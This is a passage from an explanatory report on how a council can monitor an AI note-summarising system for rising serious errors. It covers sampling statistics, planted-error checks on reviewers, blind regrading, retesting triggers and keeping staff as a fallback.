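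Monthly samples are much worse at detecting a rise in serious errors because these are rarer. At release, 0.5% of typed-note summaries omitted or distorted a critical fact, so the council should expect one in a sample of 200. A trigger of four such errors would go off in about 2% of months even if the rate hadn't changed. The true rate would have to rise to about 2.7%, more than five times the original, for the trigger to have an 80% chance of going off in a given month. At a rate of 2%, the council's tolerance, it would go off in only 57% of months.

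The council should therefore investigate every serious error it confirms, whatever the monthly total. It can also run cheap scripted tests on thousands of notes with planted facts to show quickly whether a new version has started to omit allergies.

Two further checks, repeated every month, help to explain a change in the error rate. The first is to run the same set of about 100 original test notes through the model again. The second is to grade the new summaries alongside some old ones, without telling the graders which are which. If the new summaries contain more errors than the old ones, the model has probably changed. If the graders have become stricter, they will find more errors in the old summaries than they did before. If neither has changed, the most likely cause is a change in the incoming notes.

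The second check is to plant known errors in a few summaries before they go to reviewers, and remove the errors before anyone uses the summaries. If reviewers caught 27 of 30 planted errors in January but only 18 of 30 in June, they are probably checking less carefully.

The UK framework calls for retesting whenever new data, a new model release or a change to the surrounding software alters a system. For the council, a sensible list of triggers would be:

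- a new model, prompt or setting
- a new kind of document or reader
- a monthly error count at or above the trigger
- any confirmed serious error
- a clear fall in the share of planted errors that reviewers catch

The council should also decide in advance what will happen to the summaries while it investigates. If it has kept enough trained staff, they can go back to reading the notes themselves. Without a fallback, the council may feel forced to keep using a system it no longer trusts.
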